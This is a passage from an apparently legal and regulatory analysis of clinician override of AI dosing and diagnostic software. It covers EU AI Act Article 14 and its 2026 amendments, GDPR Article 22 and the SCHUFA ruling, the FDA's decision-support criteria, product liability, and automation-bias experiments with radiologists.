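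The duty is also hard to enforce. Suppose the manufacturer of the dosing software puts one slide about automation bias in its training course and the line "AI suggestions can be wrong" on the start screen. A notified body would struggle to say that doctors have not been made aware of the bias. It could learn much more from a test of how many wrong doses doctors sign, but point (b) does not require one. Doctors who know about the bias may still fail to resist it, as experiments with clinicians can show. Some of its causes, such as a lack of time on a busy ward, lie outside the product.

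The Act's other means of raising awareness has become weaker. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required manufacturers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and under the new text they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

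Still, Article 14 requires more than point (b). Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and under paragraph 2 oversight must aim to minimise risks. If tests showed that the screen design leads doctors to accept nearly every wrong dose, the manufacturer would struggle to call that oversight effective, regardless of its training materials. The manufacturer could argue that providing the five abilities is enough because paragraph 4 exists "for the purpose of implementing" the paragraphs before it, but this is not very persuasive because it would make the word "effectively" redundant. However, the Act sets no threshold for effective oversight, so two notified bodies could apply different ones.

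One can also defend the legislature's caution, because a duty to prevent automation bias would be difficult to write. A doctor who accepts a dose without checking it behaves the same way whether the dose is correct or wrong. A manufacturer could reduce acceptance by making the software tiresome to use, but patients would then miss correct doses as well. A better rule might require manufacturers to measure how often users accept wrong outputs and to reduce that rate as far as possible.

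The MDR's duties on foreseeable hazards and use error already come close to such a rule for medical devices. The criticism of point (b) is therefore more serious for AI systems with no comparable product safety law, such as software that screens job applicants. For a dosing program, the gap is mainly a lack of clarity. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the state of research on automation bias, which would narrow the gap without a change in the law.

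### Which devices Article 14 covers

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment, which under the MDR means assessment by a notified body. The firm says clinical decision-support software normally meets both conditions.

According to a table in the Medical Device Coordination Group's MDCG 2025-6, devices in class IIa, IIb and III are high-risk if they use AI. Ordinary class I software is not, because its manufacturer declares conformity without a notified body. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption are not high-risk either. Since Rule 11 leaves very little medical software in class I, the in-house exemption is probably the more important gap in practice.

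Under the in-house exemption, a university hospital could build the same antibiotic software that a company sells, train it on similar data and use it on similar patients, but have to meet only the MDR's general requirements. The company would have to comply with Article 14. The Commission's December 2025 proposal could widen this gap. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, it would let a hospital pass its in-house devices on to legally separate institutions where this would benefit public health.

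Software can also be high-risk because of what it is used for. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including emergency triage of patients, so triage software can fall under Article 14 even if it needs no notified body.

The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI function that serves only user assistance, efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Taylor Wessing welcomes this as a way to keep purely ancillary features out of the high-risk category. The change will rarely help makers of decision-support software. Stand-alone decision-support software is itself the device, so the definition of a component doesn't matter. Where the AI is part of a larger device, the exception for dangerous failures will usually apply. For example, a company might describe software that sorts brain scans by urgency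 as an efficiency feature, but if the software fails, a stroke patient may wait too long.

### When the duties start

The amendments come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start of the high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the start was postponed because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission had first proposed to make the start depend on whether supporting measures such as standards and guidance were ready. The legislature chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

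| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit duplicated requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the MDR to apply for designation under the AI Act |
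| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Article 14, start for AI medical devices that need a notified body |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Two of these dates could apply to emergency triage software that also needs assessment by a notified body. The Omnibus requires the manufacturer to follow the MDR's assessment procedure but does not specify whether Article 14 applies from December 2027 or August 2028. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date.

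Under the amended Article 43(3), the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, as part of its MDR assessment, so manufacturers will not need a separate assessment for Article 14 (amended text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to a system sold before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. According to the recitals, the relevant sale is that of the first unit of a type and model. If the company sells its antibiotic software to one hospital in 2027, it can therefore keep selling the same version to others in 2029 without complying with Article 14. The MDR still applies to every copy sold.

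The meaning of "significant change" is less clear. One sentence in the recitals protects a system as long as its design remains unchanged, while the next ones, like Article 111(2), refer to significant changes. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen should not count, but retraining the model on two more years of patient data might, and software makers routinely make changes like that.

The rule may discourage improvements to the override. Suppose doctors complain in 2029 that they can't easily change the suggested dose. If the manufacturer redesigns the prescribing screen, it may have to bring the whole product into line with the AI Act, including the requirements on data and record-keeping, which it might avoid by leaving the screen alone. The MDR limits this problem because it requires manufacturers to act on any unacceptable risk they learn of once the product is on the market, regardless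 of the AI Act.

Manufacturers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Article 111(2) does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, so it is unclear whether this deadline applies to much of the older software in countries where most hospitals are public.

### The power to limit duplicated requirements

The Commission could limit Article 14's requirements before August 2028 without any further vote on the AI Act. Article 2(13), added by the Omnibus, requires it to adopt delegated acts that specify where the AI Act's high-risk requirements may be limited because a product law such as the MDR already covers the same matters. This power applies to Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, but not to Article 26, so the Commission can't use it to relieve hospitals of their duties as deployers.

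The Commission can limit an AI Act requirement by delegated act only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that requirement, and the limitation does not lower the overall level of protection under the AI Act. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three months. Until the Commission has adopted such an act, manufacturers must meet both laws in full, as Taylor Wessing points out.

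Whether the MDR offers equivalent protection on override is debatable. A manufacturer could argue that Annex I already requires it to control the risk of wrong outputs, starting with safe design, and that this protects patients at least as well as a list of abilities that applies only where appropriate. But the MDR's duty on override is only implied and depends partly on the manufacturer's own risk analysis, and the MDR does not mention automation bias. These weaknesses would make it difficult to set aside point (d) altogether. The Commission could more easily accept a manufacturer's MDR usability tests as evidence for Article 14 as well.

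### The proposal to move medical devices to Section B

The Commission's proposed revision of the MDR, COM(2025) 1023, includes a more radical change. Previous sections discussed the proposal's effects on the MDR's Rule 11 and Annex I. According to *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), the revision responds to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The proposal's full title also mentions a change to Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the EU product laws that the Act builds on.

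That list has two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which currently include the MDR. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to products under the laws in Section B, such as those on civil aviation, and the Commission is supposed to add similar requirements to those laws instead. The proposal would move the MDR from Section A to Section B.

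Article 14 and Article 26, which covers hospitals, would then no longer apply to medical devices. The Commission could bring similar requirements into the MDR under the new Article 5(8), but according to the proposed recital it only "may" do so "where needed". Until it did, the clinician's ability to override would depend only on the MDR's general requirements.

The Omnibus moved the EU's machinery law to Section B, but to avoid a legal gap it also obliges the Commission to write the relevant AI requirements into that law, with effect from 2 August 2028. The proposal for medical devices has no comparable deadline. If the legislature adopted it unchanged, a factory robot could be subject to a binding rule on human oversight while software that suggests antibiotic doses was not.

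The change to Rule 11 in the same proposal could have a similar effect, even if the MDR stayed in Section A. Software that moved down to class I would no longer need a notified body, so it would usually no longer be classed as high-risk. Gleiss Lutz doubts that much software would move, because the proposed wording could put software in class IIa merely for being used in "non-serious situations".

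### The industry and the doctors

MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, wants a single route to market through the MDR and has lobbied for it with COCIR and the digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026), published on the day of the political agreement on the Omnibus, argues that the MDR already has rigorous safety and performance requirements, and that adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar" but makes compliance more complex and could delay patients' access to new technology. Machinery obtained an exemption after pressure from Germany but medical devices did not, so the association now looks to the revision of the MDR.

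The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, had taken the opposite position in March. CPME's *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) calls for deleting the move to Section B because the move would stop important safeguards from applying. It lists human oversight first, then the management of AI-specific risks such as bias, declining performance and poor training of deployers' staff. CPME responds to the complaint about duplication by saying that Article 8(2) of the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine the two sets of requirements, and that the Commission has published guidance on how to do so. It would prefer more guidance to another change in the law.

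CPME has the better argument on override. The claim that the AI Act does not raise the standard is roughly true only for a careful manufacturer, whose risk analysis under the MDR will lead to an editable dose field anyway. If a manufacturer's risk analysis plays down wrong outputs, Article 14 gives the notified body an express requirement to hold the manufacturer to. The industry has a stronger case on paperwork. Different terms for the same party in the two laws, separate guidance and late standards cost money, and small companies are affected most. But joint standards and a single assessment, both of which the Omnibus provides for, would remedy this without giving up Article 14.

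### Where Parliament and the Council stand

During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to move medical devices to Section B, and the Council wanted to keep the AI Act's requirements alongside the MDR's. The Council prevailed in the agreement of 7 May 2026. That agreement settled only the Omnibus, and the revision of the MDR is a separate procedure. Gleiss Lutz was therefore probably premature in concluding from it that the Commission's plan to exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act would not be implemented. Taylor Wessing expected the revision of the MDR to become the main forum for the question.

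Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position on the revision, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. Together with Parliament's stance in the spring, this suggests that the move to Section B has considerable support in Parliament. Redacción Médica reported in November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

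The member states agreed on the Council's position at a meeting of health ministers on 8 December 2026 (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). The same day, TÜV-Verband welcomed progress on the reform in *Medizinprodukte* but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. The association represents German testing companies, some of which are notified bodies and earn money from such checks. Even so, its warning suggests that the Council has moved somewhat from its May position.

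Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. Unless that text has taken effect by 2 August 2028, Article 14 will begin to apply to medical devices on that date as planned, subject to any limits the Commission has set by then.

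## Why does the clinician have the final say, and who is liable?

Clinicians have the final say over decision-support software because national law makes them responsible for the patient's treatment, and because the manufacturer has chosen to sell software that informs them rather than acting by itself. Data protection law also restricts decisions made without human involvement, but no single EU rule gives clinicians the final say. If a patient is harmed, the clinician or hospital is liable for careless treatment under national law. The manufacturer is liable for defects under EU product liability law, even if the clinician could have overridden the output.

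### Where the authority comes from

A manufacturer could use the same model to advise a doctor on antibiotic doses or to run an infusion pump, and the device's risk class depends on which it chooses. But a manufacturer can't give anyone the right to prescribe, so if it states in the instructions that the physician decides, it is describing an authority the physician already has.

The clinician's final say comes from national law. The MDR leaves the organisation and delivery of medical care to the member states, which decide who may prescribe an antibiotic and what standard of care patients can expect. The details differ, but courts generally compare a doctor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful doctor in the same field. In Germany, for example, section 630a of the Civil Code requires treatment to follow the generally accepted professional standards of the time, unless the parties agree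 otherwise. The final say is part of the doctor's duty to the patient, so a doctor who signs every suggestion unread, however good the software is, or who rejects suggestions on a whim will struggle to meet such a standard.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also protects patients from purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to give a dose that can damage the kidneys surely qualifies. National rules on who may practise medicine, not Article 22, require the human who takes part in the decision to be a doctor.

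### Three ways to dose an antibiotic

The antibiotic software could suggest a dose and leave the doctor to write the order, as in the earlier sections. It could instead place the order itself and give a doctor half an hour to cancel it, or it could adjust the infusion pump directly.

| | Suggestion | Automatic order | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Shows 750 mg on the screen | Orders 750 mg, effective after 30 minutes | Changes the pump's rate |
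| If the doctor does nothing | The existing prescription continues | The patient gets 750 mg | The patient gets the dose the software sets |
| Who decides on the dose | The doctor | The software, unless a doctor cancels in time | The software, within limits set by a doctor |
| How the doctor overrides it | Prescribes 500 mg | Cancels the order and prescribes 500 mg | Stops the pump or sets the rate by hand |

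The automatic-order version goes beyond decision support because its output alone can affect the patient, though the manufacturer would probably still call it decision support, since a doctor can cancel every order. If the doctor on night duty spends that half hour resuscitating someone on another ward, the patient gets a dose that no doctor has considered. The record will show an order that nobody cancelled, just as it would if the doctor had checked the dose and agreed with it.

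A doctor who signs the software's suggestions without reading them protects the patient no better than automatic orders would. But when each order needs a signature, the pharmacy does not send the drug if nobody signs, whereas an automatic order goes ahead even if nobody is paying attention.

The best argument for automatic orders is that hospitals already use standing orders. Nurses adjust insulin according to a written scale that a doctor has approved in advance, and a doctor who switches on the antibiotic software has arguably approved its doses in the same way. But the insulin scale shows the doctor which dose follows from each blood glucose level, while a doctor who switches on a trained model approves doses that nobody has calculated yet. This might still be good treatment if the limits are narrow and the evidence is strong. The doctor has then delegated the dosing, and the manufacturer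 should state this in the intended purpose and show that the software is safe when nobody reviews the order.

Automatic ordering also changes how the law applies. Rule 11 of the MDR covers software that informs decisions, so it fits less well when the software acts unless someone objects. This is unlikely to put the software in a lower class, because under Annex VIII, software that drives or influences the use of another device takes that device's class, and the strictest applicable rule prevails. The larger change is in the risk analysis, where cancelling the order becomes the main safeguard. The AI Act's term "reverse", which has little application when the software only makes suggestions, would fully apply here.

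### Closed loops and Rule 22

For the closed-loop version, the most important provision is Rule 22 in Annex VIII of the MDR (unrelated to Article 22 of the GDPR). According to *MDCG Releases Guidance on Classification of Medical Devices (MDCG 2021-24)*, by the device consultancy NAMSA, the rule puts active therapeutic devices in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines" how the device manages the patient. The rule's own examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators.

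The antibiotic pump appears to fit, because it treats the patient and the software's estimate of the drug level determines the treatment. The manufacturer could object that the diagnostic function is not built in, because the hospital laboratory measures the concentration. That objection isn't very convincing, since the pump acts on the software's prediction and not directly on the laboratory's measurement.

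Read literally, Rule 11 already put the suggestion version in class III, and only the international grid supported class IIb. Under Rule 22, the closed-loop version cannot be class IIb. The class matters because a notified body assesses the technical documentation of every class III device, but only representative samples for most class IIb devices. Casus Consulting's *MDCG 2021-24 Guidance on Classification of Medical Devices Rev.1* (2026) shows that the Medical Device Coordination Group has revised its table of examples and practical notes, so older advice on the rule may be out of date.

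It would also be hard to argue that Rule 22 does not apply when an order goes automatically to the pump. Even with half an hour to cancel, the system manages the patient if nobody cancels.

In a closed-loop system, the doctor still decides whether to start the treatment, sets its limits and watches the patient. The duty of care remains, but it applies more to supervision than to each dose.

### How heavily can a human decision lean on a score?

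Article 22 of the GDPR should not apply when a doctor signs off on the software's suggestion, because a human seems to have made the decision. The EU Court of Justice made this less certain in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, a judgment about credit scores known as *SCHUFA*.

SCHUFA is a German company that uses personal data to estimate how likely people are to repay a loan, and sends the scores to its customers. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what her score was based on. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

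The CJEU held that Article 22 still covered the score. The article applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and the calculation was automated. The effects were significant enough because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played a determining role, producing it was itself an automated decision.

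The judges placed the decision at an earlier stage, where no human was involved. An employee's later sign-off could not change that, so they did not have to ask whether anyone at the bank had reviewed the application carefully enough. They did this partly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its automated score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information.

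The judgment does not set a percentage above which reliance becomes too heavy or describe a review that would have been sufficient. A commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks respond to low scores.

### Does SCHUFA apply to medicine?

Some of the reasoning about credit scores also applies readily to clinical software. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predictions about a person's health, and a wrong dose can do more harm than a refused loan. A hospital may also know as little about how a model works as a bank knows about how a credit score is calculated. If the doctors on a ward sign nearly every suggestion within seconds, a patient's lawyer could argue that the software plays the determining role.

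But in medicine, a high rate of agreement is weaker evidence that the software made the decision. The doctors may sign because the software is usually right, and the statistics count a doctor who works out 750 mg independently the same as one who signs without reading. Doctors also see the patient, often have information the software lacks, and have a professional duty to use it. To show that the software had really made the decision, a patient would need evidence of how the doctors reached theirs, such as how long they took and whether they looked at the laboratory values.

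The gap in protection is also smaller in a hospital. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, with one company calculating the score and another acting on it. A hospital that uses dosing software is normally responsible under the GDPR both for the calculation and for the treatment, so the patient can ask the hospital for an explanation. The hospital can only provide one if the manufacturer has given it enough information.

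When a doctor actually considers a suggestion, the decision should therefore remain a human one, even if the doctor usually agrees with the software. Automatic orders are closer to *SCHUFA*, as are scores that determine which patients a doctor sees at all. Suppose a hospital invites only patients above a certain risk score for a scan. Patients with low scores then almost never get a scan, and because no doctor looks at their files, nobody knows there is anything to override.

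If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, it prohibits the automated decision unless the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Decisions based on health data also require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. Hospitals often process health data on the ground that they need it to provide care, but that ground is not enough for these decisions.

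This could be a problem for the closed-loop pump. A patient with severe sepsis may be unconscious and unable to consent, so the hospital would need a law that permits automated dosing. A CE mark alone does not settle whether the MDR is such a law, because the MDR regulates the product and doesn't give the patient the right to challenge a decision, which the CJEU counts among the minimum safeguards. The manufacturer could still argue that the MDR authorises automated dosing by allowing the device on the market, and a court might hesitate to apply Article 22 so strictly to a treatment that works.

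### The American test: can the clinician check the reasoning?

In the United States, unlike in the EU, a doctor's ability to check the reasoning can take decision-support software outside device regulation altogether. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a decision-support function is not a device if it meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them in guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

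1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

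The fourth criterion requires much more than a way to reject the output. The FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm and what data they used. The software should also show what data it has on the patient and what is missing. In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram and comes with a description of its 100,000 training cases from 10 clinical sites. It is still a device because the doctor can't see which details from the patient's record it uses, which of them influenced the recommendation, or whether the developers tested it on independent data.

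Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision also fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA notes that automation bias increases in such situations. In its examples for the heart drug digoxin, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the drug is not a device if it also meets the fourth criterion. Software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for high-risk patients is a device.

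The antibiotic software would probably be a device in the US as well. It gives one exact dose, which counts as a specific treatment output. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, and its examples of this exception include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But the dosing software also uses readings from a bedside monitor, and under the guidance even hourly heart-rate measurements count as a pattern. Its advice may also be time-critical in severe infections. A simpler program that listed guideline doses for stable patients, based on single laboratory results, might avoid device regulation in the US but would still be a device in the EU.

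The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has revised its guidance on clinical decision support software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute.

European law is less flexible. Ratescu, von Mühlenen and colleagues compared the US and EU systems under the 2022 guidance in *Clinical Decision Support Software Approach Updated in the U.S* and found the EU's treatment less nuanced. They also described a British rule that depends on whether the professional can follow the software's entire decision pathway and review the raw data. They work for the drug company Novartis and the law firm Sidley, but their criticism is fair, because the wording of Rule 11 makes no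 allowance for software whose reasoning is easy to check.

The American approach, however, exempts software on the assumption that clinicians can review the basis for its advice, and exempt software does not go through the FDA's premarket review, which could test that assumption. The guidance says only that some developers may need to do usability testing. In the EU, the manufacturer of most decision-support software has to satisfy a notified body, which can ask for evidence that doctors catch wrong doses. This seems the better arrangement for a safeguard that depends on human attention, even though it is slower and more expensive.

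### When the clinician follows a wrong suggestion

Suppose the doctor signs for 750 mg when the right dose was 500 mg, and the patient suffers permanent kidney damage. The patient may have a claim against the doctor or hospital and another against the manufacturer.

National law governs the claim against the doctor or hospital, and the main issue is usually whether a careful doctor would have noticed the error. If the software used the morning's creatinine value and a much higher one had since arrived in the record, a court may well decide that the doctor should have seen the newer value. But if the model has learned the wrong relationship between body weight and dose, and the 750 mg it recommends looks normal for this patient, a careful doctor could easily have approved the dose too.

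The claim against the manufacturer falls under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, as implemented in national law. The directive expressly covers software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

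A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. One wrong dose does not prove a defect, because no one can expect a prediction to be right every time. But the court must also consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes a tired doctor approving a plausible dose without checking it, even if the manufacturer argues that the doctor was there to catch mistakes.

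The directive makes it easier for the patient to prove a defect. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the harm that occurred. A missing override could therefore lead to this presumption, for example if Annex I of the MDR required an editable dose field and the manufacturer locked it. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a breach of its express requirement for an override should be easier to show than a breach of the implied one in the MDR.

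Some faults will be too technical for a patient to prove, even with the manufacturer's documents. If proving a defect is excessively difficult and the patient shows that one is likely, the court must presume the defect. It can presume the causal link on the same basis. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under Article 13, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient even if a third party, such as the doctor, also helped cause the damage. If a software defect and the doctor's careless signature together caused the kidney damage, the patient can recover the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. The manufacturer can also argue that the doctor alone caused the damage, for instance by ignoring a clear warning about this patient.

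According to a recital of the EU Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers need enough financial cover for potential liability claims, in proportion to the device's risk class and type and the company's size.

### When the clinician rejects a correct suggestion

Now suppose that 750 mg is right, but the doctor distrusts the software and prescribes 500 mg. The infection spreads and the patient dies. The family will rarely have a claim against the manufacturer, since the software suggested the correct dose. They might have one if a defect led the doctor to reject that dose, such as a display that showed another patient's kidney values next to it.

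The doctor's liability depends on national law and on what a careful doctor would have done with the information available at the time. Rejecting the software's advice is not negligent in itself. If the patient's creatinine was rising and the published guideline recommended a lower dose, the doctor had a good reason to reject the advice, even if the software turned out to be right. The family would also have to show that the higher dose the software recommended would probably have saved the patient, or meet whatever other test of causation their national law applies.

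Overriding the software could become legally riskier as the software improves. If good studies show that it doses more accurately than doctors do, and specialists come to treat its use as normal practice, the doctor would still have the final say, but a court may expect a reason for overriding it.

The records may also put pressure on doctors. If a doctor rejected a correct dose, the family's lawyer can find in the file both the dose and the time the doctor dismissed it. A doctor who followed a wrong suggestion can at least point to the software. Doctors may therefore accept suggestions they doubt, which would weaken the check that the manufacturer relies on. Courts can limit this problem by asking in both cases whether the doctor had good reasons at the time.

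### Which products and companies the new directive covers

The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", and the old directive covers only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. A correction of 7 May 2026 fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, uses the original wording.

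A copy of the antibiotic software sold in 2025 remains under the old directive of 1985, which doesn't mention software, so the patient's lawyer may first have to argue that software is a product. For some years, two patients harmed by the same error may have different rights because their hospitals bought the software at different times. Updates will complicate this because the new directive treats a substantially modified product much like a new one in calculating time limits, and it may be hard to decide whether retraining a model modifies it substantially.

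A patient generally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product was first placed on the market or put into service, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

Hospitals can become liable as manufacturers too. The EU directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, which may include a university hospital that builds its own dosing software. However, the product must have been put into service "in the course of a commercial activity", and it is unclear when a public hospital treating its patients meets that condition.

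A hospital can also become liable by changing how purchased software works. Suppose its IT department sets the prescribing system to sign the software's suggestions automatically after 30 minutes. The hospital has turned a product sold to advise doctors into one that orders drugs. That could be a substantial modification, which can make the hospital liable as the manufacturer of the altered product. The MDR similarly transfers the manufacturer's obligations to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market.

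### Do clinicians carry the blame for faults they can't see?

Doctors have reason to be wary of having the final say. If the software contains an error they could not have detected, they still signed the prescription. The manufacturer and the hospital can both say that the doctor was free to choose another dose, even though the hospital may have bought the software to save the doctor's time.

In principle, the law does not shift blame for hidden software defects onto the doctor. A doctor is normally negligent only for failing to take reasonable care, which doesn't include finding an error hidden in a model's weights. The doctor or hospital is liable for carelessness, but the patient can claim against the manufacturer for a hidden defect without proving that anyone was careless. The doctor's signature does not reduce that claim.

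The objection has more force in practice. The patient knows the doctor and may never have heard of the software company. Even a doctor who wins in court may have spent years defending the case, perhaps while also facing a disciplinary inquiry. Hindsight also makes errors look easier to spot than they were. Once everyone knows that 750 mg was too much, the creatinine value in the corner of the screen seems an obvious warning. Judges and expert witnesses may then expect clinicians to be more vigilant than they are in experiments, where they often miss wrong outputs.

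The objection does not justify taking the final say away from doctors, because patients would lose the protection of someone who can notice that they are getting worse. It does show that a doctor may be able to reject an output without being able to tell that it is wrong. An editable dose field lets the doctor change the dose but does not help them recognize an error. Before a court blames a doctor for accepting a wrong dose, it should ask what the doctor could have seen and how much time they had to look.

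The FDA's fourth criterion was written for another purpose, but it would be a useful guide here. A doctor can fairly be expected to notice an outdated creatinine value if the software showed its inputs, their age and the main reasons for the dose, and the doctor had time to read them. If the software showed only "750 mg", the doctor had little to check, and more of the responsibility should fall on the manufacturer. National courts could also use this reasoning to help divide the cost between manufacturer and hospital after the patient has received compensation.

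### What a disclaimer can do

The usual statement that software does not replace clinical judgement gives the manufacturer little protection against an injured patient's claim. Under Article 15 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a contractual term cannot limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the patient, even if the hospital accepted that term when it bought the software.

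If the software orders 750 mg whenever nobody objects, an on-screen disclaimer saying that the physician decides does not make it decision support. SCHUFA similarly argued that its customers made the actual decisions, but the judges looked at what happened after a low score. A court or notified body assessing dosing software should likewise look at what happens on the ward.

A specific disclaimer can have some effect. "Do not use this dose if creatinine has risen by more than half since yesterday" tells the doctor when to reject the output. It forms part of the product's presentation, which a court considers when deciding whether the product was defective. It may also increase the legal risk for a doctor who ignores it. "Always use clinical judgement" does very little of this because it doesn't tell the doctor what to look for. Even a specific warning will not excuse a manufacturer that could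 have removed the hazard through design.

The manufacturer and the hospital can agree by contract which of them bears the cost if the hospital uses the software on patients whom the manufacturer has excluded, so far as national law allows. A hospital should read such clauses closely before it buys. If it promises to "review every output", the manufacturer could later rely on that promise to recover compensation from the hospital, even if the ward never had enough doctors to keep it.

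## Do clinicians reject wrong AI outputs in practice?

Clinicians often fail to reject wrong AI outputs, even when they are free to. In a series of experiments, researchers planted errors in an AI system's advice, and most groups of doctors became less accurate. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated cases, with far more errors than a product on the market should produce. A large Swedish trial in real care found that radiologists detected more breast cancers with AI than without it. A clinician's power to override can therefore be an unreliable safeguard even in software that does patients more good than harm.

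### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from benign to highly suspicious. The researchers simulated an AI system that suggested a category for each image, and the radiologists believed it was real. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

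A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), studied AI false alarms on brain scans. Nine readers each checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a normal variation in the blood vessels as an aneurysm.

The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category for mammograms, and how often readers rated a brain scan as unremarkable when the AI's finding was a false alarm.

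| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false alarm shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. The very experienced readers of brain scans called just as many scans unremarkable with the false alarms as without them, though each rate is based on only 30 readings. In mammography, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. In a clinic, that error would tend to cause unnecessary follow-up rather than a missed cancer.

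The mammography experiment has two weaknesses. First, the radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so some of the 12 images with wrong suggestions may simply have been difficult. A more recent simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), has the same problem. It counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone. Second, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research, 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

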